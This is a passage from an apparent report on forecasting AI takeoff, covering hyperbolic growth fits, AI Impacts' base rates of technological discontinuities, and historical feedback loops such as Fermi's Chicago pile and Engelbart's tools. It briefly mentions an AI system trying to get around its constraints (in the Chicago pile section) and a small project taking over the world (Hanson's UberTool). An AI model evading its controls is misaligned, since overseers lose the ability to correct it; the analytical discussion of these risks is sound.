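Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the population record with data up to 2023 and found roughly exponential growth until about 3000 BCE, then a gentle acceleration until about 1700. The steep hyperbolic curve fits only the three centuries from 1700 to 2000, and it would reach infinity in 2030, close to the date predicted in 1960. Around 1700 the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled compared with the older trend, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution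 and fossil fuels. This supports an accelerating curve for the modern period and a break before it, so neither reading alone fits the whole record.

Yakovenko's own forecast is harder to accept. He replaces the old curve's infinity with a symmetrical peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. At the current rate of about 60 million deaths a year, even a world with no births would lose only about 2 billion people in those 32 years. Deaths will rise as populations age, but births would still have to almost stop for the population to follow his curve. The United Nations' central projection in 2024 was a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Yakovenko's data show that population growth no longer follows the old curve, but the shape of his forecast comes from a mathematical device for avoiding infinity.

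Under Henry Adams's law of acceleration, each phase of history lasts the square root of the number of years in the phase before. A religious phase of 90,000 years led to a mechanical phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An electrical phase of about 17 years and a final one of about 4 would then bring human thought to its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the later phases would take about 20 and 4.5 years, and the limit would fall in 2025, which has already arrived. The law fails regardless of what happened, because its answer depends on the unit of time. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, so in months the electrical phase lasts five years instead of 17.

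### How little the ancient figures can show

The hyperbolic reading depends on growth having accelerated long before the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, looked for evidence of this and found very little. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The better-grounded archaeological data fit the hypothesis no better and, if anything, counted slightly against it. He concluded that growth certainly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that a one-off change explains this at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend.

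A small error in the population estimates is enough to reverse the apparent acceleration of ancient growth. One standard set of estimates puts the world population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. On those figures, the average doubling time shortened from about 1,850 years before AD 1 to about 1,130 years after it. If the true population in AD 1 was one and a half times as large, the doubling time instead lengthened from about 1,670 years to 2,040. Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, accepted that the real error could easily be larger than that.

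Christiano still preferred continuous acceleration. Three exponentials have more parameters than one hyperbolic curve, so they should fit better, but they fit poorly after 1500, where the data are best. He also thought that discarding the doubtful centuries removes evidence against continuous acceleration as well as evidence for it, because growth between AD 1 and 1500 was slower than a smooth hyperbolic curve would predict.

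In the discussion under Garfinkel's essay, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had used the wrong test. Garfinkel mostly asked whether growth rose in full proportion to the size of the economy, as in Kremer's version, where p = 2. Roodman pointed out that any p above 1 leads to infinity, so rejecting p = 2 does not rule out his own estimate of 1.55. He was open to the idea that growth accelerated in episodes, but he did not think this implied a calmer future, because if Hanson's next growth mode doubled the economy every two weeks, the mode after it could follow within days.

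The dates implied by older data are a further reason for caution. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* extrapolated from different periods and found that the record from AD 0 to 500 implied infinite growth somewhere between 1700 and 2000, while the record from 500 to 1000 implied it around 2100. Hyperbolic curves do repeatedly give dates near the present era, but those dates span several centuries, which is too wide a range to help forecast AI over the next decade.

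### A century of steady growth

Recent decades have the best data but are the hardest to explain with hyperbolic growth. Roodman tested his model by fitting it to the data up to each date and calculating how likely the next figure was. World output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 exceeded 90% of his simulations, so nineteenth-century growth outpaced earlier trends, but every figure since 1990 has been lower than the model predicted.

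Growth since the 1950s has been much slower than the hyperbolic model predicts. A reader's objection quoted in Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* starts from 1955, when the world economy was growing by just under 6% a year. Output has since doubled four times, and the growth rate has fallen by almost half. With Roodman's value of p, four doublings should have multiplied the rate by about 4.6, to around 27% a year. Starting in 1955, during the post-war boom, makes the gap look larger, but no reasonable starting year would close it.

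*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) argues that total factor productivity has grown more slowly than even a steady exponential. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, so it is a rough measure of the economy's technology. If American productivity in 1947 is set to 1, it has risen by about 0.025 every year since. That was 2.5% growth at first, but after forty years the level had doubled, so the same yearly gain was only 1.25%.

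To test this, Jones and colleagues fitted an additive model and an exponential model to the years 1947 to 1983 and used both to predict 1984 to 2019. The additive forecast stayed close to the actual path, while the exponential one climbed well above it. The additive model also predicted better in most of 23 countries, and the exponential model's ten-year errors were 30% to 60% larger. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out a curve that bends upwards only slightly.

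This is good evidence against an acceleration already under way in the twentieth century. It is weaker evidence about the future, because the yearly gain has jumped before. In the American data it more than tripled between the 1930s and 1950, when firms adopted several new technologies on a large scale, and neither model could have predicted the increase.

Additive growth, in which the next gain in technology does not depend on the level already reached, is also compatible with an explosion. In Roodman's example, each generation adds technology in proportion to what it spends, regardless of how much technology it already has, and the economy explodes because spending rises with output. But the American economy did not get larger yearly gains over the century despite spending far more on research, which suggests that ideas became harder to find. Whether AI could overcome that difficulty depends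 on the returns to research effort.

Tom Davidson addressed the past century of steady growth in a 2021 report on "explosive" growth, meaning growth of 30% a year or more. At that rate, output doubles in under three years. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* summarises his reply that growth has risen greatly over the long run, that nobody fully understands why, and that 120 steady years are too few to rule out another rise. This is a sound argument against the claim that explosive growth is impossible, but it doesn't establish whether the probability is 2% or 50%.

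The case for a fast takeoff is that AI could restore the broken link in Kremer's loop. *1960* (2019), an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, describes this link as turning money into researchers. Farming societies did this by growing more food, which supported more children. Industrial societies buy tractors, which raise output but don't produce new ideas. If AI systems could do research, a richer world could buy more of them, and their discoveries would make it richer still. Software can be copied much faster than a child grows up, so the limit that stopped the population curve would not apply. Other limits might, since experiments and construction would still take time.

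Whether growth becomes explosive depends on how much work AI takes over. According to Cold Takes, most standard growth models predict explosive growth if machines take over all research and all production of goods, and Karnofsky thinks automating research alone would probably be enough. Davidson's list of objections includes the absence of explosive growth in any part of the economy and limits to automation. If a few essential tasks still need people, those tasks limit total output, however cheap everything else becomes.

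### Testing whether an acceleration has begun

In a 2021 paper, the economist William Nordhaus proposed tests for an approaching economic singularity. He asked whether computing can replace other inputs easily enough to dominate the economy. If it can, several things should happen before growth becomes extraordinary. Productivity growth should rise year after year. Owners of capital should receive a growing share of national income as machines replace workers, and computers and software should make up a growing share of all capital. Consumers should spend a larger share of their money on information goods as these become cheaper. If they spend a smaller share instead, slower-improving services such as nursing and teaching come to dominate the economy and hold growth down.

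Most of the tests came out negative. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were rising, as the theory requires, but slowly, and productivity was not accelerating. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. Productivity is still not accelerating in the newer figures that Jones and colleagues use, which run to 2022. It has grown by about the same amount each year, and its percentage growth rate has fallen.

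These readings are from before AI systems did much research, and the productivity test would respond late in any case. If an automated sector made up 1% of the economy and doubled every year while everything else grew by 3%, total growth would be 4.0% in the first year and 4.9% in the second. Statisticians could easily mistake that for a few good years. Growth would pass 9% in the fourth year and 30% in the seventh. The sector's share of the economy would show the change much sooner, because it would almost double in each of the first few years. The sector could still stall, as Hanson warned, so a forecaster should check each year whether its doubling time is holding as its share rises.

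## Counting how often technologies have jumped ahead of trend

World output reflects thousands of technologies, so a sudden advance in one may not visibly change the total. To learn how often such advances happen, a forecaster has to track technologies individually. The research group AI Impacts did this to find out whether AI might jump ahead of its trend. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as an abrupt advance far above the level expected from past progress, and measures its size in years.

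### Measuring a jump in years

Measuring jumps in years lets researchers compare technologies as different as ships and explosives. Under AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they fit a straight line or an exponential curve to the records before the advance, work out how long that trend would have needed to produce the same gain, and subtract the years that actually passed. If a technology makes no progress for a century and then makes a century's worth at once, the result is zero, so the advance doesn't count as a jump.

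Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, are a simple example. The first one worked below 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) in 1911, and by 1986 the record had risen to 35 kelvin, an average gain of 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 a new ceramic raised the record to 93 kelvin. That 58-kelvin increase would have taken 141 years at the earlier rate but took only one, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* records a discontinuity of 140 years.

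The result depends on the assumed shape of the trend. If we treat the same records as exponential growth of about 2.9% a year, the jump shrinks to 34 years. The result also depends on the measure used. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 was about 400 years ahead of trend in weight, but Nuño Sempere's separate study in *Discontinuous Progress* put it about 40 years ahead in length. Warships of the period grew along a roughly hyperbolic curve, and against that curve the ship was little more than a decade ahead in weight.

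AI Impacts calls a jump "large" if it equals at least a century of progress at the previous rate, and "robust" if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to lie well outside it.

### The ten large jumps

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported that ten events produced large, robust jumps in the 37 trends it examined (the project's own tables list 38).

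| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 | Egypt began building colossal stone monuments |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Electric signals replaced ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | A new attempt after the first cable failed |
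| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 | The German army wanted to frighten a distant city |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 | Aircraft gained enough range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | over 100 | A new theory of bridge design and a valuable site |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 | A new source of energy |
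| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | about 500 | Rockets gained enough range |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 | A new class of materials |

Only the nuclear weapons and the superconductor came soon after a surprise in basic science. The *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun were one-off projects that engineers could probably have attempted earlier if anyone had seen a reason to. The ship weighed about five times as much as any before it. It never filled its holds and lost money for years, until its owners sold it and it laid the second telegraph cable.

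The flight and the missile came from steady progress that passed a threshold. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but they could not set an Atlantic record until one of them could fly the whole way. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liners. A missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to travel at around 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, while the fastest aircraft in the same series managed 288. Anyone who saw that rockets were improving faster than aircraft could have forecast that the record would leap when a rocket gained the range to cross.

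### Nuclear explosives

The largest jump on the list, nuclear weapons, is also the one people cite most often. Over the previous thousand years or so, the best explosives had gone from half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, to roughly twice its strength, doubling about once every 500 years. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 was about 4,500 times as strong as TNT, or about eleven doublings beyond the best earlier explosives. At the earlier rate, that would have taken roughly 5,500 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates about 7,000 years from more exact data, and its other ways of drawing the trend all give more than 3,000.

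Physics explains most of this. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, pointed out that nuclear reactions typically release about a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, and that even the weakest nuclear fuel releases far more than the strongest chemical one. She also argued that early nuclear weapons could not have been weak, because a nuclear explosion needs a minimum mass of material. A commenter disputed this, noting that the United States later built a warhead with the force of only 10 tons of TNT. Another replied that such a weapon is still very powerful for its weight, which is the quantity being measured.

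The United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 money on the Manhattan Project, but Grace suspected that the spending mainly made the atomic bomb arrive sooner. Physicists had considered such a weapon plausible only since about 1939, and the war made it worth paying to build one quickly. A smaller budget would probably have produced a similar jump some years later.

The first nuclear weapons showed no clear jump in explosive force per dollar. In 2014 dollars, the explosive force of a ton of TNT cost about $10,400 from TNT itself in 1920, about $5,600 from ammonium nitrate, and about $16,800 from an early nuclear bomb, or $111,000 with a share of the development costs. The comparison is only rough because the figures for the older explosives leave out the bomb casings.

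Progress also stayed fast after the jump. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, gives the best ratio to TNT in 1960 as 5 million. That is another ten doublings in fifteen years, or one every eighteen months. (When writers compare an AI takeoff to nuclear technology they usually mean the chain reaction inside a reactor, which is a different event.)

### From the count to a base rate

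The probability we get from the ten events depends on what we divide by. The last column applies each rate to one measure of AI over the three years to the end of 2029.

| Divide by | Rate of large, robust jumps | Implied chance by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Trends | 12 of 38, or 32% | Unknown, since the trends cover very different periods |
| Years, averaged across trends | 0.1% a year | 0.3% |
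| Years, all added together | about 0.02% a year | 0.06% |
| New data points | 1.4% each | 22%, if AI sets six records a year |

The two extremes differ by a factor of more than 300. Adding all the years together gives too low a figure, because most of those years come from sparse ancient records, while nine of the ten events happened after 1850. Counting data points gives far too high a figure for AI, because records in the older trends often stood for decades or centuries, which left room for a large gain, whereas a new AI model usually has to beat one only a few months old. A rate of 0.1% a year, or a few times that for a fast-moving field, is more reasonable than either.

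Grace also reports that, on average, 14% of a trend's total progress came in large, robust jumps. Someone who assumes that AI will eventually reach a given level could use 14% as a starting estimate of the chance that a single jump will carry it past that level, without having to estimate when that will happen.

### Why these trends are not typical

All these rates are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts went looking for jumps. It collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped ahead of trend, and had not examined about fifty of them. Discover reported that the project offered between $50 and $500 for a strong example. AI Impacts describes its 32% as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump.

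Other biases lower the count. Researchers followed several trends for only part of their history and discarded possible jumps where the records were poor. Grace also found many discontinuities where she wasn't particularly looking for them, and concluded they were more common than she had thought.

A technology's fame was a poor guide to whether it had jumped ahead of trend. Penicillin caused no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling steeply. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of trend, but the data are doubtful. Computer chess improved so smoothly that a point four years ahead of trend stands out.

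Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors were not looking for discontinuities. He judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the sample. He guessed that a third of those 12 would pass a test as strict as AI Impacts', leaving 4 in 50, or 8%, a quarter of AI Impacts' figure.

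The guess of one third has a little support. AI Impacts had already investigated seven of the technologies that Sempere thought had plausibly made a big jump, and three had passed. At that rate, about 5 of his 12 would pass. But he was judging whole technologies, mostly from their Wikipedia entries, while AI Impacts was measuring particular trends. In his database (Sempere 2020, *Added techprior database*), he rates aviation as a big discontinuity because the Wright brothers were more capable than earlier pioneers. AI Impacts found only one jump of over ten years in airspeed records, in 1956.

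Sempere also estimated how long big jumps took to happen. Among technologies that made one after 1750, the average wait was 88 years, counted from 1750 or from the start of the technology if that was later. He took this to mean that a technology that will jump at some point has about a 1% chance of doing so each year. Multiplying that by a 10% chance that a technology ever jumps gives 0.1% a year, the same as AI Impacts' average. The agreement is partly luck, since AI Impacts' figure includes ancient records and trends chosen for their jumps.

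For AI, he raised the estimates to a 30% chance of a jump at some point and, if there is one, a 2% chance of it happening in any given year, or 0.6% a year overall. He said he had not derived this adjustment in a principled way, and that the probabilities might hold only while people do the research.

### What the rates say about a tenfold pace

The base rate of large jumps has little bearing on the sample question from the first section, whether AI progress will run at ten times its 2026 pace by the end of 2029, because fast progress can also be smooth. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, at the recent pace of 14 points a year, a large discontinuity would need a single model to score about 1,400 points above the previous one. If progress ran at ten times that pace and companies released a better model every month, each model would gain about 12 points. That is ten months of progress in one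 month, or a discontinuity of nine months. AI Impacts ignores discontinuities of less than ten years, so a full intelligence explosion could happen without adding to its count.

The reverse mistake is also possible. One exceptional model could gain 70 points at once and pass the six-month test suggested earlier, even if progress then returned to its old rate. A forecaster can guard against this by requiring two such six-month periods in a row.

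Changes in the rate of progress are more relevant to the question. Grace noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change in rate, and that in 14 of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity. Some of these changes in rate were very large.

| Measure | Earlier rate | Later rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land speed record | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | 91-fold |
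| Superconductor temperature | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year | 14-fold |
| Airspeed record | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | 8-fold |
| Books produced in Western Europe | doubling in 104 years | doubling in 43 years | 2.4-fold |

A tenfold acceleration on a single measure therefore has precedents, but they are weaker than they look. Grace called her observation a quick one that needed checking, and the superconductor figure includes the 1987 jump itself. Such rates do not always last. At 164 mph a year, the land speed record would have risen by 1,640 mph in a decade, but the current record, set in 1997, is only 763 mph. Both the land speed and superconductor records also sped up when a new kind of machine or material replaced the old one, whereas the sample question is about a whole field.

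A jump on one measure may also matter little to society. AI Impacts sorted its trends by how closely they tracked the purpose of the activity. Of the 39 large discontinuities, including the doubtful ones, 32 were in features of products, such as the size of a ship. None were in the six trends that roughly measured how well a product did its job. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages over about 1,400 words. An advance can also be gradual for the people making it but sudden for everyone else. European shipbuilders improved their vessels gradually, but the Aztecs encountered all those improvements at once.

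### What would justify a different rate for AI

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI of roughly human ability across most tasks) reviews the reasons given for expecting AI to be unusually prone to jumps. It finds none of them convincing but treats the question as open. The page calls the ordinary base rate of jumps "extremely low", based on about five confirmed jumps of more than ten years. The full count found fifteen robust ones, so forecasts should start from a somewhat higher base rate.

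One argument for expecting a jump in AI is that intelligence may depend on a single simple algorithm, so whoever finds it will leap ahead. AI Impacts would accept this if there were strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple, and if simple inventions turned out to cause jumps more often than others. Another argument is that developers can copy a finished AI system onto a huge number of computers at once. AI Impacts replies that this is true of all software, and that the copies normally replace a slightly worse program already running on the same machines, so copying can make a jump larger but can't cause one.

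A third argument is that small technical gains can cross a threshold of great practical value, as when a boat first becomes good enough to reach the next island. AI Impacts answers that if people can see that crossing the threshold will pay a hundredfold, they will spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to cross it, so the gain per dollar will hardly jump. This reasoning fits the costs of early nuclear weapons, but it assumes that investors see the threshold coming.

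AI Impacts would also expect more jumps if some recent AI system had leapt well ahead on a measure that researchers had already been trying to improve. It had heard this claim about AlphaZero, a program that mastered several board games with one method, but had not investigated whether anyone had previously worked on mastering several games this way.

The page treats the intelligence explosion separately because each step would be only a little faster than the last, so it would not strictly be a discontinuity. It objects that feedback loops are common and very rarely run fast enough or long enough to dominate the world around them. A strong reason to expect this loop to be unusually fast and persistent would overcome this objection, as would measurements of the loop's parts that implied very rapid growth.

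## How earlier feedback loops worked and what limited them

AI Impacts is right that most feedback loops never come to dominate the world around them, but a few grow very fast. To tell them apart, it helps to ask how much each round adds, how long a round takes, and what share of the inputs the loop itself supplies.

Ord gives the example of a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, and the volume rises a step each time it does. The amplifier determines the size of each step. Its electricity comes from outside the loop, and the howl stops getting louder once the amplifier reaches full power.

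A loop can also fade because each round adds too little. Yudkowsky illustrates a sceptical view of self-improving AI by assuming that improvement grows only as the natural logarithm of effort. An effort of 1,000 units then produces 6.908 units of improvement. If the AI adds those units to its original effort, the improvement rises only to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.

### The nuclear chain reaction

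In fission, a neutron splits the nucleus of a uranium atom, which releases energy and a few more neutrons that may split other nuclei. The reproduction factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another one. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, holds steady at exactly 1 and grows exponentially above 1. Uranium-235, the form that splits most readily, releases 2.4 neutrons per fission on average, so k can't exceed 2.4. In a reactor, k stays close to 1 because many neutrons escape or hit something that absorbs them.

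Each generation multiplies the number of neutrons by k. When k is only slightly above 1, a doubling takes about 0.69 ÷ (k − 1) generations, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. This gives the approximation

doubling time = 0.69 × generation time ÷ (k − 1)

in which the generation time is the average time between one fission and the next one it causes. Nave, in *Control Rods for Fission Reactors*, takes the example of k = 1.001 and a generation time of a thousandth of a second. A doubling then needs 693 generations but lasts only about 0.7 seconds, which would leave operators almost no time to react.

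Real reactors are slower because a small minority of neutrons are released late. More than 99% are "prompt", meaning they leave the nucleus almost at once. The rest are "delayed" because they come from fragments of split atoms, which can take seconds or even minutes to release them. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)* (1993) gives an example in which a generation lasts 0.00005 seconds for prompt neutrons and 12.5 seconds for delayed ones. Only 0.65% of the neutrons are delayed, but they raise the average generation time to 0.0813 seconds, about 1,600 times the prompt figure.

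Enrico Fermi and his colleagues built the first reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium, in a squash court at the University of Chicago and started it on 2 December 1942. With all the neutron absorbers removed, k was about 1.0006. The first two rows of the table combine that value with the handbook's generation times, so they describe the Chicago pile only roughly.

| Basis | Generation time | Doubling time |
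|---|---|---|
| If all neutrons were prompt | 0.00005 seconds | 0.06 seconds |
| With 0.65% delayed | 0.0813 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Observed in Chicago | | one to two minutes |

The observed value is a range because the original report is ambiguous. In *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, Fermi (1952) wrote that the intensity doubled about every minute but also gave a "relaxation time" of about two minutes for the same conditions.

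By either figure, the reaction grew slowly enough for people to control the pile by hand. They used strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, and any one strip could stop the reaction. The operators pulled the last strip out, waited a few minutes for the power to reach the level they wanted, and pushed the strip back to where k was 1. After that, they only had to move it a centimetre or two from time to time, mainly to correct for changes in air pressure.

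This method works only within a narrow range of k. If we count only the prompt neutrons, k in the Chicago pile was 0.9946, so the reaction could not grow without the delayed ones. If the full k had been about 0.6% higher, the prompt neutrons alone would have sustained the growth. By Yudkowsky's figures, the pile would then have doubled its output every tenth of a second, roughly a thousand times faster than it did. A surge of this kind destroyed the Chernobyl reactor in 1986.

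An observer who had only a graph of the pile's slow, regular growth would have had no warning of this danger. Fermi's team knew about it because physicists had already measured the delayed neutrons. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* describes an experiment from May 1942 in which Snell, Nedzel and Ibser bombarded uranium oxide with neutrons, switched off the source and counted the neutrons still emerging. After about forty runs, they estimated that 1.0% (±0.2 percentage points) of all the neutrons were delayed by at least a hundredth of a second. Their estimate is somewhat above the modern figure, but it was enough to show that people could control a reactor.

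The team also used measurements to predict the threshold. As they added layers to the pile, they divided the square of its effective radius by the neutron activity at its centre. In theory, this ratio falls to zero when k reaches 1. It fell from 390 at layer 15 to 149 at layer 36 and 25 at layer 51. Extrapolating the ratio to zero put the threshold at layer 56, and they stopped at layer 57. Their calculations before construction had been less accurate. According to the U.S. government account, the pile reached its critical size at three-quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required.

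Yudkowsky said he meant the pile as an illustration, not an argument by analogy. He pointed out that nobody understands intelligence as well as Fermi understood uranium, so nobody can calculate when self-improvement will become self-sustaining. He also noted that uranium bricks don't push the control rod back out, whereas a capable AI system might try to get around its constraints.

### How physicists found the loop

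Less than ten years before the Chicago experiment, experts disagreed about whether such a loop was possible. Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* reports that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, thought it was not. In a speech in September 1933, he called the hope of getting power from atoms "moonshine". He had good reason to doubt it, because physicists were firing particles at nuclei and nearly always missing, so their machines used far more energy than the few hits released.

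Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech and thought of a way round the problem. If an element released two neutrons for every one it absorbed, the reaction would supply its own projectiles. Szilard patented the idea but could not find a suitable element.

The answer depended on a property of nuclei that nobody had measured, so more argument could not have settled the question. Fermi had split uranium in 1934 without knowing it. He thought he had made new elements heavier than uranium, and in 1938 he received the Nobel Prize for that work.

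Late in 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch realised that the uranium nucleus had split. By April 1939 two groups at Columbia University, one including Szilard and the other Fermi, had published measurements showing that fission released extra neutrons.

Even then, physicists did not know whether a chain reaction would work. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) explains that impurities would absorb some neutrons and others would escape, which might keep k from ever rising above 1. Physicists began experiments to measure k in July 1941, and a year later they knew enough to choose a design.

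A forecaster in 1937 could therefore do little better than guess whether the loop existed. By the summer of 1942, before any reactor was built, the same forecaster could have estimated how fast the loop would run at any given k. Most of the uncertainty disappeared within four years because physicists measured the parts of the loop. Past inventions would have been little help, since none depended on how many neutrons a uranium nucleus releases.

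### Steam, machine tools and chips

Once the uranium is in place, a nuclear chain reaction needs only neutrons to continue, and each round produces them for the next. Feedback loops in technology need people, materials and buyers in addition to their own earlier output. One reader of the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky made this point about industry, where each new level of technology required coal, iron, land, workers and food for the workers as well as the previous level.

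In 1712 Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine that pumped water out of a coal mine in the English Midlands. The engine burned coal and, by draining deeper seams, helped miners reach more of it. It wasted nearly all the heat from its fuel, but that hardly mattered at a mine, where coal was cheap. British coal output rose from about 3 million tons in 1700 to 287 million in 1913, doubling every 32 years on average.

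Steam power drained the mines, lifted the coal to the surface and later hauled it to customers by rail. But in 1913 miners still cut more than 90% of British coal with hand tools, and the industry employed over a million people. Labour was the scarce input in this loop, which had supplied its own fuel from the start.

Machine tools, such as lathes and boring machines, shape the metal parts of other machines, including more machine tools. In the 1770s, James Watt needed accurate cylinders for his improved steam engine, and John Wilkinson's new boring machine could make them. Steam engines later drove whole workshops of machine tools.

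Around 1800 the English toolmaker Henry Maudslay built lathes in which a master screw guided the cutting tool, so that a worker could produce accurate screws quickly. Some of those screws could become the master screws of new lathes. However, a lathe copies the faults in its master screw, so a new lathe made this way would be no more accurate than the old one. Most of the improvement in each round came from skilled toolmakers, who measured the errors and corrected them.

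Computers have done a growing share of the work of making their successors. In 1971, engineers drew the layout of Intel's first microprocessor, which had 2,300 transistors, largely by hand. A modern chip can have tens of billions, so engineers use software to place and connect them and to simulate the circuit before a factory makes it. Chan and colleagues mention this loop as a precedent for AI systems that build better AI systems. They suggest the difference may be how much of the next generation the AI systems would produce themselves.

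Chip design still depends on engineers, who decide what a chip should do and track down its faults. Manufacturing adds long delays, since a new factory takes years to build. Ord estimates that a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced method of printing circuits, would take decades to develop. He also notes that the regular doublings of Moore's law have required more and more labour and capital. Faster design tools have therefore helped sustain exponential progress without making the doublings come faster and faster.

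Like the delayed neutrons, the factories lengthen each round. Yudkowsky calls an AI system "prompt critical" if it can quickly turn its gains into further gains, for example by rewriting its own software, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

### Engelbart's tools for making better tools

The American engineer Douglas Engelbart set out to create a feedback loop in research itself, in which his team at the Stanford Research Institute would use its own tools to develop better ones. In 1962 he proposed using computers for "augmenting human intellect". In a passage that Nielsen (2015) quotes, he said he wanted to help people understand and solve complex problems through a whole way of working rather than a set of isolated tricks. At a public demonstration in 1968, his team showed the computer mouse, videoconferencing and early forms of shared documents and linked text.

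Hanson used this history to argue against the idea that one small AI project could outpace the rest of the world. He imagined a company called UberTool that would repeatedly use its tools to improve those same tools, until it could more or less take over the world. In his 2008 post *Friendly Teams*, he suggested that Engelbart's project had been an ideal case for such a plan. Engelbart had picked the most powerful technology of the century, foreseen in detail what the tools would look like and led a skilled team. His ideas spread around the world, but his team did not outpace everyone else.

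Yudkowsky replied in a post, "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", which is now in the book of his debate with Hanson. He accepted that the mouse had made people more productive, but argued that it had not made them much better at finding the next productivity improvement, so the gains did not build on one another.

This distinction matters because even a modest gain would have been explosive if it had applied to all the work and recurred in every generation. If the first generation of tools had taken two years to develop, and each generation had made people 10% faster at all the work of developing the next, the second would have taken 1.82 years, the third 1.65, and so on. As in Solomonoff's example, the total time would have approached a limit, in this case 22 years, so a series that began in 1968 would have reached infinite speed by 1990.

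Neither condition held. A mouse speeds up editing and pointing, but it barely shortens the time it takes to think of a good idea, find a fault in a program or persuade a sponsor to pay for the next version. Yudkowsky's explanation is therefore plausible, though nobody appears to have measured how much faster Engelbart's tools made his own team. One participant in the debate doubted that the effect was small, and asked whether modern computers had really made office workers only 10% more productive than in 1950, even at creating better computer tools. Another thought Engelbart had been right, because computers did help people build better computers and did spread everywhere, but that most of the inventions came from outside his laboratory.

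On that last view, the loop worked but was too large for one team to own. This supports Hanson's doubt that a small project could take over the world, at least while the project depends on others for ideas and equipment. It is weaker evidence against fast acceleration across a whole field.

### How the remaining work limits the speed-up

A short calculation explains why these loops did not run away. Suppose a project takes 100 days and each step has to wait for the one before. A new tool makes a share f of the work instant and leaves the rest unchanged. The project now takes 100 × (1 − f) days, so it runs faster by a factor of

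1 ÷ (1 − f)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. The last column of the table shows what happens if the tool makes its share of the work ten times as fast instead of instant.

| Share of work affected | Days left if instant | Speed-up if instant | Speed-up if ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2 times | 1.8 times |
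| 90% | 10 | 10 times | 5.3 times |
| 99% | 1 | 100 times | 9.2 times |

Most of the acceleration comes at the end. Automating the first half of a 100-day project saves 50 days but only doubles its speed. Raising the automated share from 90% to 99% saves just nine more days but makes the project ten times faster. Someone who watches only the overall pace could therefore see little change for years while the automated share rises steadily.

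Repeating the loop does not remove the limit. If Engelbart's tools had affected 30% of the work of making better tools, a two-year round would still have taken at least 1.4 years, however good the tools became. Ord argues similarly that an AI system might redesign the software around it within seconds, but that software is a tiny part of what makes a better AI researcher. He therefore expects the gains to run out quickly if everything else stays the same.

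The speed-up can exceed 1 ÷ (1 − f) when fast work replaces some of the slow work, because the formula assumes that people can't avoid the slow work. Chip designers, for example, once had to build more trial circuits to find their mistakes. As computers became faster, designers could find many of the same mistakes in a simulation, so they needed fewer slow and expensive trials.

The limit also weakens when people can do the slow work in parallel. Coal is the clearest example. Output grew almost a hundredfold while miners still cut by hand, as mine owners opened new coal faces and hired more miners, who did not have to wait for one another. Cutting by hand limited each miner's output, but the country's total could keep growing as long as more people became miners. Research is harder to divide, since one experiment often depends on the result of another.

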